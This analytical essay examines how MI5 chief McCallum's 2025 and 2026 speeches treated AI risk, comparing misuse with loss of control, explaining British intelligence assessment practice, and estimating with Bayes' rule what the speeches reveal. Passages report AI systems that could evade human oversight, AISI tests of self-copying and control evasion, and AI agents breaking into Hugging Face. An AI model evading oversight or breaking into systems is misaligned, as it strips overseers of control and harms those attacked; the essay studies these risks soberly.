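He also introduced the subject differently. Rediff quotes him as saying that in thirty years at MI5 he had received reports of "untold thousands" of threats and had learned to assess them soberly. "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation," he said, before adding that the national security risks of AI were real. This gave his concern more weight than his 2025 assurance that he did not want to alarm his listeners. However, he said it before he came to any particular risk, so it supports his remarks on AI as a whole and gives no special backing to the part about AI systems themselves.

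He then set out four kinds of misuse. AI was "already supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. It could produce propaganda tailored to an individual. MI5 had "caught terrorists" trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, with AI-enabled drones a new development. He gave the most weight to the fourth, AI's potential to raise the risk from existing or new bioweapons, though this was "not yet realised".

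McCallum's claim about terrorists is stronger than the one he made in 2025. He said then that terrorists "already try" to use AI, which a chief could say after reading the news. His later claim, that MI5 has caught them doing so, is about the service's own casework, and a court case could in principle confirm it. His claim about cyber attacks is easy to overstate. He said that AI was supercharging a contest, which involves defenders as well as attackers, but CNN's headline, which Egypt Independent also ran, left the defenders out.

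His ranking of bioweapons is also easy to misread. He placed them first among the ways people might misuse AI, but did not compare them with the risks from AI systems themselves. DV introduced the quotation by saying that bioweapons worried him most, which a reader could take to mean that he found them more worrying than the possibility of AI systems escaping human control.

He then turned to "the potential risks posed by AI itself", in a passage that LBC quotes. He called these risks the alignment problem, a term he credited to "those working in the field", and explained it with his remark about an actor smarter than people.

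The word "actor" is new. In 2025 he spoke of "systems" and used "actor" only for states. MI5 officers routinely talk about state actors and threat actors, so calling an AI system an actor puts it in the same category as the adversaries they investigate. He may only have wanted a simple word for a general audience. Still, a year earlier he had said that AI might never "mean" harm, and "actor" suggests something that pursues aims of its own.

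In 2026 he was more emphatic than in 2025 about how much the subject matters, but less specific about the danger. In 2025 he described a specific risk, that a system could evade the people who are supposed to oversee it. In 2026 he described only a difference in intelligence, and his remark that people have never faced a smarter actor would be true even if nobody ever built one. The 2026 passage does not contain the words "autonomous", "oversight" or "control".

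MI5's wording became firmer in one respect. In 2025 the service "need[ed] to scope out" the risks, which put the work mostly in the future. In 2026 the matter was already getting attention inside the service, though "attention" could mean anything from a few officers reading research papers to a permanent team.

It is harder to tell what the services were doing about the alignment problem. Rediff quotes McCallum as saying "These risks are real" and that MI5, GCHQ and MI6 were working closely with AISI "to take them on", partly by keeping "the capability edge against those who mean the UK harm". Rediff prints these lines straight after the ones on bioweapons, so "these risks" may mean misuse alone. Even if he meant to include alignment, the only measure he described was aimed at people. Having better AI than Russia or a terrorist group would help to defend against them, but it would not make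 AI systems easier to control.

### Prepared text and answers

McCallum said more about bioweapons when journalists questioned him after the speech, LBC reports. One concern was that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain capability if the guardrails on AI systems did not work as intended. He said many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for the past 25 years but had not found them easy to get, and that AI might now put dangerous knowledge into their hands. A separate risk, he said, was that AI could generate pathogens nobody had seen before.

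This argument is fuller than the one in the script because it covers what would have to go wrong and which step AI could make easier. Manningham-Buller did not identify that step in 2006, when she said that tomorrow's threat might include such weapons. McCallum was talking about knowledge, but a terrorist would also need materials and laboratory skill, and it is less clear how much AI would help with those. He repeated that the risk of terrorists gaining such knowledge was "not yet manifest".

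LBC's headline said that terrorists could get bioweapons "if guardrails fail". That condition comes from McCallum's answers to questions, as his script, as quoted, did not mention guardrails. The Reuters summary, as NDTV ran it, says his greatest concern about misuse was terrorists developing bioweapons "or even creating new pathogens", which combines a sentence from the script with a risk he described separately in reply to a question. It also says that AI "presented a risk in itself", where McCallum had spoken of "potential risks".

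El Balad also reports a remark by McCallum without making clear whether it came from the speech or the answers. He said he was worried by the speed of developments, and that MI5 specialists who study what Britain's adversaries might do over the next five years were finding that AI was shortening those timescales. He saw it as his job to make the service change faster than people usually like. This is one of his more informative comments on AI because it describes an effect on MI5's own planning, but it is about misuse, since the specialists study adversaries.

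None of his reported answers is about the alignment problem, perhaps because journalists did not ask about it or because their editors preferred to report on bioweapons. His reported remarks on AI systems themselves therefore all come from the scripts, in both years. This makes it unlikely that he was improvising, and it also means that the public has not heard him explain the subject unprepared.

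### What the word counts show

The two passages can be compared by the number of words he gave to each part. The 2025 counts come from the full text, while the 2026 counts come from the sentences that Rediff and LBC quote. The 2026 counts leave out his announcement of AITAC, which the reports quote only in fragments.

| Part of the AI passage | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing the subject | 28 | 64 |
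| Misuse by people | 28 | 70 |
| Benefits and MI5's own use | 87 | – |
| The risk from AI systems themselves | 53 | 55 |
| Disclaimers and lead-in to that risk | 51 | – |
| What the services are doing or thinking about | 46 | 74 |
| Total | 293 | 263 |

Press reports of McCallum's 2026 speech may have left out some sentences about AI, but probably not many. TASS counted eleven mentions of AI in the published speech. The sentences counted in the table contain nine, and the name of the new centre adds a tenth. If TASS counted correctly, only one mention is missing, although McCallum could also have talked about the technology without using the term. In 2025 he also referred to AI eleven times, ten times by its initials and once in full.

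On this evidence, he spoke about AI for roughly as long in 2026 as in 2025, and he described the risk from AI systems themselves in about as many words. The misuse section grew from 28 words to 70. His description of the risk from AI systems was nearly twice as long as the misuse section in 2025, but shorter in 2026.

The tone changed mostly because he removed assurances and hedges. In 2025 he surrounded the risk with assurances about hype, Hollywood and his own optimism, but he offered nothing similar around the alignment problem in 2026. He used "may", "might" and "potential" a total of five times in the 150 words on autonomous systems in 2025, but in the 66 words of 2026 he used only "potential", once. These counts are small, and a speechwriter's dislike of repetition could explain some of the difference, but they are consistent with the change from "scope out" to "the serious attention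 it is getting".

Neither passage indicates how likely the danger is. However, in a lecture on mathematics published by MI5, its Director General described the service's work as managing serious risks, where officers rarely have certain knowledge and have to make difficult decisions "based on probabilities". In his 2026 update, he roughly ordered the misuse cases from those already happening to those not yet realised. He offered nothing comparable on AI systems themselves in either year, so it is impossible to say whether he thought the danger had become more likely between the two speeches. He could have dropped the disclaimers because he was more worried, or because he no longer expected ridicule.

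The shift is therefore real but narrower than usually described. In 2025 McCallum added loss of control to a list that had previously contained only human adversaries. In 2026 he kept it on the list and discussed it seriously and without apology, but gave more space to the adversaries.

### MI6 and GCHQ

Successive MI6 chiefs have discussed AI mainly in terms of whether human spying still matters. Younger argued in 2018 that it would matter more. In 2021, Moore presented AI as one of several fields in which hostile states hoped to gain an advantage. In Prague in 2023, he said that AI would search open information very thoroughly, which would make the secrets beyond its reach more valuable. He also wanted MI6 and its allies to be first to master the ethical and safe use of AI. Although this resembles the language of AI safety, he was talking about how intelligence services should use the technology.

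Metreweli came nearest to McCallum's subject. In December 2025, two months after his first remarks on autonomous systems, she said that control over advanced technologies was passing from states to companies and sometimes to individuals, and that some algorithms were becoming as powerful as states. Her concern was which people hold power, so quoting the second remark as a warning about AI that escapes control would misrepresent it. McCallum was concerned with whether people would remain in control at all, so a company with a very powerful system would be an example of his concern only if it lost control of that system, while Metreweli's concern would apply even if it kept control.

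GCHQ was not the first of the services to speak about autonomous systems, although it employs many of the government's computing specialists and includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In 2021, when Fleming was Director, it published a paper on AI ethics that discussed fairness, transparency and accountability in the systems GCHQ itself would use. In a lecture at Imperial College London that April, Fleming spoke about the risk that technological leadership would move east and that states with other values would set the rules. Keast-Butler, who succeeded him in 2023, has said that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs.

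The NCSC's assessments of AI and cyber attacks in January 2024 and May 2025 also focused on what attackers would do with the technology. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a 2026 lecture that the centre had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May, and believed about three-quarters of them were linked to states. Horne, who is not a Chief, treated AI as a tool for attackers.

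GCHQ's directors speak at many conferences, and some of their remarks are never published, so one of them may well have mentioned loss of control without attracting notice. Even if none has, that would not show disagreement, because a director might leave public discussion of the subject to AISI while GCHQ worked on it in private.

McCallum, the head of MI5, has spoken publicly on the other services' behalf. In 2025 he named GCHQ, but not MI6, among the organisations that people would expect to be thinking about autonomous systems. In 2026 he named both as working with AISI on the risks of AI. His remarks are the best public evidence so far that either service's chief might share his concern about systems that escape human control.

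## A chief's words, a service's position and a formal assessment

The Independent reported in 2025 that British spies had begun work on rogue AI, and its source was a speech by MI5's Director General. Readers likewise attribute one person's words to a whole service when they say "MI5 thinks". The phrase can refer to the Director General's own opinion, his service's institutional view, a formal assessment by analysts, or the policy of the government that MI5 serves. These often agree, but an outsider needs different evidence to establish each.

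Evidence of a chief's own opinion includes first-person remarks, unprepared answers and statements made after retirement, when the chief no longer speaks for anybody else. An institutional view is a position that a service holds and acts on as an organisation. Good evidence of one would be staff and money assigned to a subject, the same position from officials below the chief, or a successor who keeps to it. A formal assessment is a written judgement that analysts make under set procedures, with stated likelihoods. An outsider needs the document, or somebody who repeats it in its own terms, to know what it contains. Government policy is what ministers have decided to do, and the evidence is in laws, budgets and ministers' own statements.

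Government policy and the formal intelligence assessment diverged before the Iraq war. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) warned that an attack would increase the terrorist risk to Britain, and the government attacked anyway, so someone who knew only the policy in 2003 would have guessed wrongly about the assessment. Eliza Manningham-Buller, who led MI5 at the time, gave her bluntest opinion only in 2010, to the Iraq Inquiry.

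### Three sentences from the AI passages

When McCallum said "I am, on the whole, a tech optimist", he was plainly giving his own opinion rather than his service's position or a formal assessment. But the statement also matched government policy. Eight months earlier, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025) that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and was optimistic about the technology. He also said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control". The mixture of optimism and concern was therefore already the ministerial line. McCallum may have been describing himself, keeping in step with ministers, or both.

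"We're on the case" is about an organisation, but he did not make clear which one. He had just named MI5, GCHQ and AISI. If "we" meant all three, there was public evidence for the claim at the time. The House of Lords Library describes two AISI teams that work on loss of control. One designs and tests ways to stop AI systems from undermining the people in charge of them, such as having staff audit behaviour that a monitoring system flags as suspicious. The other funds research into making systems follow human intentions. If "we" meant MI5 alone, outsiders had no evidence beyond his statement until he announced AITAC a year later.

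Eight days after the speech, AISI appointed Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, as its interim director, according to *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* (Hersey, 2025). This is evidence that GCHQ had a senior official for AI and that the two bodies were close. It doesn't show that GCHQ had a view on loss of control, since an intelligence agency's chief AI officer might work only on the agency's own use of AI.

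In 2026 McCallum said "we are clear" that the national security risks of AI are as real as its benefits, a position almost nobody disputes. He had referred to "my organisation" in the previous sentence, so he was presenting an institutional view. British officials often say "we are clear" to mean that they have taken a position, and the phrase does not indicate how confident they are in a forecast.

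A private meeting provides somewhat better evidence of a shared view. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, relaying *The Times*, the heads of all three services briefed the Cabinet on threats from AI shortly before the October speech. McCallum is said to have told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about. He had less reason to choose his words for effect there than at Thames House, and the joint briefing suggests that the concern was not his alone. However, the reported subject was how hostile states, terrorists and extremists might exploit AI, and the newspaper described the briefing as part of a roughly annual review, not a response to an imminent danger. The exact wording of McCallum's remark is also uncertain, because it comes from a newspaper's account of a closed meeting.

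### How analysts make a formal assessment

In 1951 American analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to about 80 per cent, although all of them had agreed to the sentence.

British analysts now avoid this problem by using a fixed vocabulary called the probability yardstick. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an official in the Cabinet Office, sets it for analysts across government. The table gives its terms and bands, with judgements that use them from the NCSC's published assessment *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025).

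| Term | Probability | Example from the NCSC's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | – |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences do not improve in time |
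| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | The release of capable open-source models makes it easier to build similar models and tools |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Skilled attackers use AI-enabled automation to evade detection and work at scale by 2027 |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more | AI continues to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient |

The bands have deliberate gaps between them to keep neighbouring terms distinct and to stop analysts from arguing over whether something is 76 or 77 per cent likely. "Realistic possibility" often misleads newcomers because it sounds stronger than "unlikely" but still means the event will probably not happen.

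Analysts may also rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, separately from likelihood. Someone who has tossed a fair coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. If handed a bent coin, the same person might also guess 50 per cent, but with low confidence, and a few tosses could change the estimate. For a danger with no precedent, such as an AI system escaping control, analysts could still choose a term from the yardstick and mark their confidence as low.

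The most senior British assessments come from the JIC, a Cabinet Office committee whose members include the three chiefs, the head of Defence Intelligence and senior officials from the departments that use intelligence. Staff of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, also in the Cabinet Office, draft each assessment from secret and open sources. Specialists from the services and departments then argue over the draft, and the committee settles the text before it goes to ministers. A chief may have argued against part of this collective judgement, or may hold a stronger opinion than colleagues would accept, so a chief's speech need not match the agreed paper.

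Two joint centres housed in MI5 make more specialised assessments. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) opened in 2003, with staff from the services, the police and government departments. It sets the national terrorism threat level without asking ministers to approve it. The Joint State Threats Assessment Team (JSTAT), formed in 2017, covers espionage, assassination, interference in politics and similar activity by foreign governments. JTAC's threat level is the formal judgement the public sees most often. Britain raised it to "severe" in April 2026. That level means an attack is "highly likely", which NDTV notes refers to the next six months. If JTAC uses the term as the yardstick does, the probability of an attack in that period is 80 to 90 per cent.

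A public statement can be much more confident than a formal assessment, even when both rest on the same kind of evidence. In March 2002 the JIC told ministers that intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes was "sporadic and patchy". That September Blair wrote in his foreword to the government's dossier that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Some new reports had arrived in between, but Lord Butler's official review concluded in 2004 that the dossier had not made the JIC's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough.

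### The NCSC's judgements and McCallum's

The NCSC published its assessment in May 2025, before McCallum first raised autonomous systems. Its analysts combined classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. They limited the assessment to the use of AI to break into computer systems, leaving out related matters such as propaganda. They looked ahead to 2027 and attached a term from the yardstick to most of their judgements, so readers can later check how accurate those judgements were.

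The analysts thought it almost certain that AI would increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The increase in reports is consistent with the forecast, although victims and investigators may also have become quicker to recognise the use of AI.

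The judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 has held up less well. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That August METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Whether this counts against the NCSC is debatable, because its analysts were forecasting what attackers would develop, and "unlikely" allows for about a three in ten chance. But the judgement is at least specific enough to debate. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, the writer asked ministers what assessment they had made of the incident's implications for AI safety.

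Such forecasts also go out of date quickly. AISI reported in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, and it found that the strongest models released since were improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Analysts who made a judgement about 2027 in the spring of 2025 based it on a slower trend.

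Formal assessments are not always worded consistently. In one place the NCSC's analysts said a widening gap between well-defended and badly defended systems was almost certain and would make large-scale cyber security increasingly important. In another they said only that AI was "likely" to make it increasingly important. They also described "a risk" that developers would put speed before security without saying how likely that was, and they published no confidence ratings. Even so, they committed themselves to far more than McCallum did. His sentences on AI systems themselves contain no likelihood, date or level of confidence in either year.

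The format does not explain the difference, because Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, included a formal judgement in his 2026 lecture. RUSI summarises it as an assessment that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. Horne specified the event, the people responsible, the target and the date and, if "likely" has its yardstick meaning, a probability of between 55 and 75 per cent.

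Press reports can lose these details. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters story, reports the NCSC as saying that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. Reuters may have been paraphrasing the judgement in Horne's lecture or reporting a newer one. Either way, "should be prepared" is advice, which can be sensible even if an attack is unlikely.

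A formal judgement on McCallum's subject would be worded quite differently from anything in his speeches. An invented example might read: "It is unlikely that, before 2030, an AI system will copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and resist removal for more than a week. Confidence is low." Analysts could defend or revise that judgement as evidence came in. His statement that such systems "may evade human oversight and control" fits any probability on the yardstick, including the remote chance at the bottom.

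He may have given no likelihood because analysts had not produced one, because they had produced one that he could not or did not want to publish, or because he thought a number would sound absurd in a speech. An outsider cannot tell which from the wording alone, but the later creation of AITAC offers some help.

### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum announced AITAC in his October 2026 update. CNA reports that MI5 had launched it "this year", so it came after the 2025 speech and was probably already running when he announced it. The centre's opening date, size, budget and the name of its head do not seem to be public.

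AISI very probably contributes to the centre, though news reports differ on who does. LBC's story on the speech names only the National Crime Agency, which pursues serious organised crime, and the NCSC. El Balad and UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* also list AISI, but both rely on *Politico*, so they count as one source. Still, no report denies that AISI takes part, and LBC's list may be incomplete. A centre meant to judge the risks of advanced AI would also be odd without the government body that tests such systems.

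McCallum said that the centre's assessments would "separate the bluster from the realities". El Balad reports that, when asked afterwards how the centre would work, he said it would study emerging trends and find the best way for Britain to understand and rank the different kinds of AI threat. UA.News lists terrorism, state threats and biological weapons among the centre's subjects, but not systems that escape control. That would fit a centre that studies only people who misuse AI, but a short news item is weak evidence of a remit, and McCallum discussed both misuse and loss of control in the speech that announced the centre.

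Ministers, not the centre, will decide how to respond to the threats it describes. Britain usually separates assessment from policy in this way, partly so that analysts have no interest in defending a decision. McCallum also said that one aim was to avoid the confusion caused by conflicting assessments and messages from different departments.

That aim suggests departments had already been giving ministers different accounts of AI threats, or that he expected them to. Several bodies could have done so, since each would naturally focus on the risks it worked on. AISI tested models, the NCSC assessed cyber threats, and since autumn 2023 a Central AI Risk Function in the science department had worked with AISI to reduce AI risks, including loss of control.

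AITAC is MI5's third joint centre of this kind, after those for terrorism and state threats. MI5 apparently had no such centre for AI when McCallum spoke in October 2025, which makes it less likely that an agreed, cross-government assessment of autonomous AI lay behind his sentence. "Scope out" is also what one would expect a chief to say before such work had been done. An assessment could still have existed, since the JIC can assess any subject its customers ask about and MI5's own analysts could have written a paper. Nor does a new centre show that earlier work was poor, since terrorism was already being assessed before JTAC was created in 2003.

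Since AITAC opened, what chiefs say about AI in their speeches has been more likely to be based on analysts' work. The 2026 passages may draw on the centre's first assessments, but McCallum did not attribute any judgement in them to it, for example by saying "AITAC assesses". Even when he ranked the misuse cases, he spoke of the weight "I'd attach" to bioweapons, which presents the judgement as his own opinion.

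The centre's judgements will depend on access to AI systems and to reports of what goes wrong with them. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that the American company Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model before release. Information about incidents in ordinary use is a separate gap. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms AISI had for receiving systematic information about autonomous systems that caused incidents in critical infrastructure, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. AITAC has much less to draw on than JTAC, which has decades of terrorist cases.

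### Loss of control in other official documents

The most obvious official sources contain little judgement of AI risk. The National Risk Register is the public version of the government's list of possible national emergencies, and officials rate the likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst case for each one. The January 2025 edition covers 89 risks, including terrorist attacks, pandemics and power failures, but has no separate entry for an AI system that escapes control. The 2023 edition did mention AI, as a long-term problem that might spread misinformation or reduce Britain's competitiveness. The National Security Strategy of June 2025 treats AI mainly as a technology in which the country needs its own strengths.

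The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is the body best placed to tell the public whether a classified assessment exists. Its main published inquiries of recent years, into Russia, extreme right-wing terrorism, China and Iran, were all about human adversaries, so its published work is of little help on this subject.

Officials outside the intelligence services had written earlier and more directly about the risk of losing control of AI. In October 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published a paper on the future risks of frontier AI. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from a future system that was misaligned or poorly controlled, and recorded that many experts thought this very unlikely. The paper considered a more severe harm than McCallum's speeches did two and three years later.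 Unlike them, it also gave some indication of likelihood, though this was the experts' view and not the government's. A few days later the government signed the Bletchley declaration, in which the countries at its AI summit acknowledged "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". By the time MI5's chief spoke of autonomous systems, concern about them had been part of stated government policy for nearly two years.

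The government also commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study what to do if control of AI were lost. RAND's report came out in July 2025, and one of its main recommendations was that governments and developers should agree on a clear, shared definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked how the science department defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, opened his reply by saying that models might behave in unforeseen ways and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously. He had given a similar answer in December 2025, adding that the risk "warrants close attention". In both answers Narayan reported that experts took the danger seriously but did not quite say that ministers did.

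The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most evidence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, covers two years of tests. For the chapter on loss of control, the institute tested three kinds of ability: basic skills that a system would need before it could do anything dangerous on its own, simplified versions of copying itself to other computers, and simplified AI research. It found that some of the capabilities needed to evade human control were improving. But Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that the early signs appeared only under tightly controlled experimental conditions, and that no model the institute tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour.

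These results measure what systems can do and do not forecast whether any system will escape. Intelligence analysts draw a similar distinction between capability and intent. AISI can run the same test on each new model and show the trend, but it has no comparable way to measure whether a model would use the ability outside the laboratory.

Elsewhere the institute has described the possible outcome more starkly. In a House of Lords exchange in January 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, a peer quoted the MI5 sentence on autonomous systems and then AISI's warning of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in a worst case. McCallum has not used language like this. AISI was describing how bad the worst case could be, while McCallum had said only that MI5 needed to study the risk, so the two quotations do not support each other as the peer implied.

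The strongest official statement so far came on 30 November 2026, about seven weeks after McCallum's second passage on AI. Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from AISI, which the government published the same day. The institute said it remained "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, because companies were using AI to build their next models and this was speeding up. It added that present safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports another warning from the letter, that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement might become visible only after the process had begun.

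The letter goes well beyond the speeches, with a mechanism, an opinion on the available defences and an admission of how unsure its writers were, none of which McCallum had offered. It still falls short of a formal assessment in the intelligence services' sense, because "could" is not a term on the yardstick and the passages Burnham read out contain no date. "Highly uncertain" is close to a low confidence rating, but the reader does not know what likelihood it applies to. AISI wrote directly to the Prime Minister, so AITAC has not become the only channel for such advice.

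Government policy then went further than anything a chief had said. Burnham told the committee that the world was at a "tipping point" and that he was setting up a Cabinet committee on AI. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he plans to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to sign a "Manchester compact" at the summit that November. ITPro quotes him as saying that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". This is a political commitment, which ministers can make without an agreed estimate of how likely the danger is.

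## How much a speech should change an outsider's estimate

Readers of McCallum's 2025 sentence about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" already have some idea of what the services probably think. How much the sentence should change that idea depends on how unlikely he would have been to say it if the services thought something else.

### The rule

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) used "diagnosticity" to mean how well evidence distinguishes between explanations. His example was a patient's high temperature, which shows that the patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness.

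Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, puts this into arithmetic:

new probability of a hypothesis = old probability × chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ overall chance of the evidence

The overall chance of the evidence is each hypothesis's old probability times the chance of the evidence under it, added up across the hypotheses. Statisticians call the old probability the prior, the new one the posterior, and the chance of the evidence under a hypothesis its likelihood. Only the ratio between likelihoods affects how far the odds shift. Evidence that is 40 per cent likely under one hypothesis and 20 per cent likely under another doubles the odds of the first against the second, as does evidence that is 4 per cent likely under one and 2 per cent likely under the other. Evidence that is equally likely under both does not change the odds.

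McCallum would probably recognise the method, since he has a mathematics degree and has lectured on how MI5 uses mathematics. Omand recommended it to intelligence officers in 2005, but warned that somebody who looks only for evidence in favour of an idea will very likely find some, and will then believe the idea too strongly. The same applies to a reader who combs the chiefs' speeches for signs of secret alarm about AI.

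### A worked example

In October 2025, the services might have judged loss of control a serious near-term threat. They might have been concerned about it and had some officers studying it, but reached no firm conclusion. Or they might have done no formal work on it, in which case McCallum was relying on general reading and conversation.

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose an outsider initially gives these three views probabilities of 10, 50 and 40 per cent. The first is low because published research at the time did not show that AI systems could escape control. The second is highest because the government had acknowledged the problem two years earlier. The third is also high because the services mostly study people, and AISI was already working on the subject.

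Next, suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that McCallum would include his sentence if the services saw a serious near-term threat, a 40 per cent chance if they had an exploratory concern, and a 15 per cent chance if they had done no formal work. The first figure is only 50 per cent because secrecy might have kept him quiet, and the last is above zero because a chief can raise a subject that ministers and scientists are already discussing.

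It is easiest to follow the arithmetic by imagining 1,000 cases.

| | Serious near-term threat | Exploratory concern | No formal work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 500 | 400 | 1,000 |
| McCallum includes the sentence | 50 | 200 | 60 | 310 |
| MI5 then founds AITAC | 35 | 70 | 3 | 108 |

He includes the sentence in 310 cases, and in 50 of those (about 16 per cent) the services see a serious near-term threat. Exploratory concern rises to about 65 per cent, and "no formal work" falls to about 19 per cent. Hearing the sentence should therefore roughly halve an outsider's estimate of the chance that the services had done no formal work, and only slightly raise their estimate of the chance that the services see a serious near-term threat.

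The last row adds the founding of the AI Threat Assessment Centre. Suppose that, once McCallum had included the sentence, MI5 had a 70 per cent chance of founding the centre under the first view, 35 per cent under the second and 5 per cent under the third. The probabilities of the three views then become about 32, 65 and 3 per cent.

The likelihoods for the AI centre have to assume that the chief had already given the warning. A chief who talks about AI in public is also more likely to set up an AI centre, so treating the two as unrelated would count some of the same evidence twice. The same mistake is easier to make with press coverage. CNA, Rediff and LBC all carried McCallum's remark that people have never faced an actor smarter than themselves, but he made it in one speech, so three reports of it are hardly better evidence than one.

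Together, the sentence and the centre multiply the odds of a serious threat rather than an exploratory concern by 2.5. They divide the odds of "no formal work" rather than an exploratory concern by about nineteen. In Heuer's terms, they are diagnostic of whether the services were working on the subject, but much less so of how worried they were.

The estimate depends heavily on McCallum's exact wording. If he had said, as The Independent put it, that spies had begun to tackle the risk, he would have been making a claim about his service's work that he would have been much less likely to make if no such work existed. If that likelihood were 3 per cent instead of 15, the probability of "no formal work" would fall to about 5 per cent on the speech alone. His own phrase, "scope out", supports a much weaker conclusion.

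### Changing the numbers

Another outsider would choose different numbers. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of Heuer's book, advises analysts to state their assumptions and test whether different ones would change the conclusion. The table shows the final probabilities, in per cent, after several such changes.

| Change to the example | Serious near-term threat | Exploratory concern | No formal work |
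|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 65 | 3 |
| Sceptical priors of 2, 38 and 60 | 11 | 82 | 7 |
| Alarmed priors of 30, 50 and 20 | 59 | 40 | 1 |
| The 2025 sentence was equally likely under all three views | 26 | 66 | 8 |
| MI5 was 30 per cent likely to found AITAC even with no formal work in 2025 | 28 | 57 | 15 |
| Both of the last two changes | 19 | 48 | 33 |

"No formal work" becomes less likely in every row, and exploratory concern is the most likely in all but one. The estimate of how serious the services thought the threat was depends much more on the priors, which account for most of its range of 11 to 59 per cent.

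Omand told a story about this, adapted from one attributed to Bertrand Russell. The chickens on a farm spy on the farmer and learn that he is ordering much more feed. Their intelligence committee has to decide whether he has become their friend or is fattening them for slaughter. The intercepted message fits both explanations, so the committee's answer depends on what it already believed about farmers. Similarly, people who think AI is dangerous and people who think it is overhyped can both read McCallum's speech correctly and still disagree about what the services believe.

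The conclusion that the services had almost certainly done some formal work is less secure than the 3 per cent implies. It assumes that MI5 would hardly ever have founded AITAC otherwise. But MI5 founded the centre in 2026, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, and terrorists' use of AI and the fear of new bioweapons were reasons enough for a centre. MI5 could have ignored loss of control in 2025 and still set one up. The table therefore includes a row with 30 per cent.

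The centre's membership is some evidence on the other side. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) names AISI among the bodies whose experts the centre draws on. AISI studies loss of control as well as misuse, so a centre that includes its experts is more likely to cover both. Someone who gave this a lot of weight might settle on 10 or 15 per cent instead of 30, which would leave "no formal work" at between 5 and 8 per cent.

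*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter in which Heuer sets out his method, warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities and suggests that analysts with different perspectives draw up the list together. The three views also leave out at least one possibility, that analysts had studied the danger formally and concluded that it was remote. The example has to count this as an exploratory concern, although it is nearly the opposite. So even a firm conclusion that the services had done some work would not show that the work had alarmed anybody.

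Later speeches by McCallum will add less evidence than they seem to, because whatever inclinations he has will affect all of them. Omand quoted Bayes's point that repeating an observation with an imperfect instrument does not remove the instrument's error. If McCallum personally finds the subject more worrying than his analysts do, a third warning from him would contain the same error as the first two. A similar warning from his successor, or from the head of GCHQ, would be stronger evidence.

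### What silence would have meant

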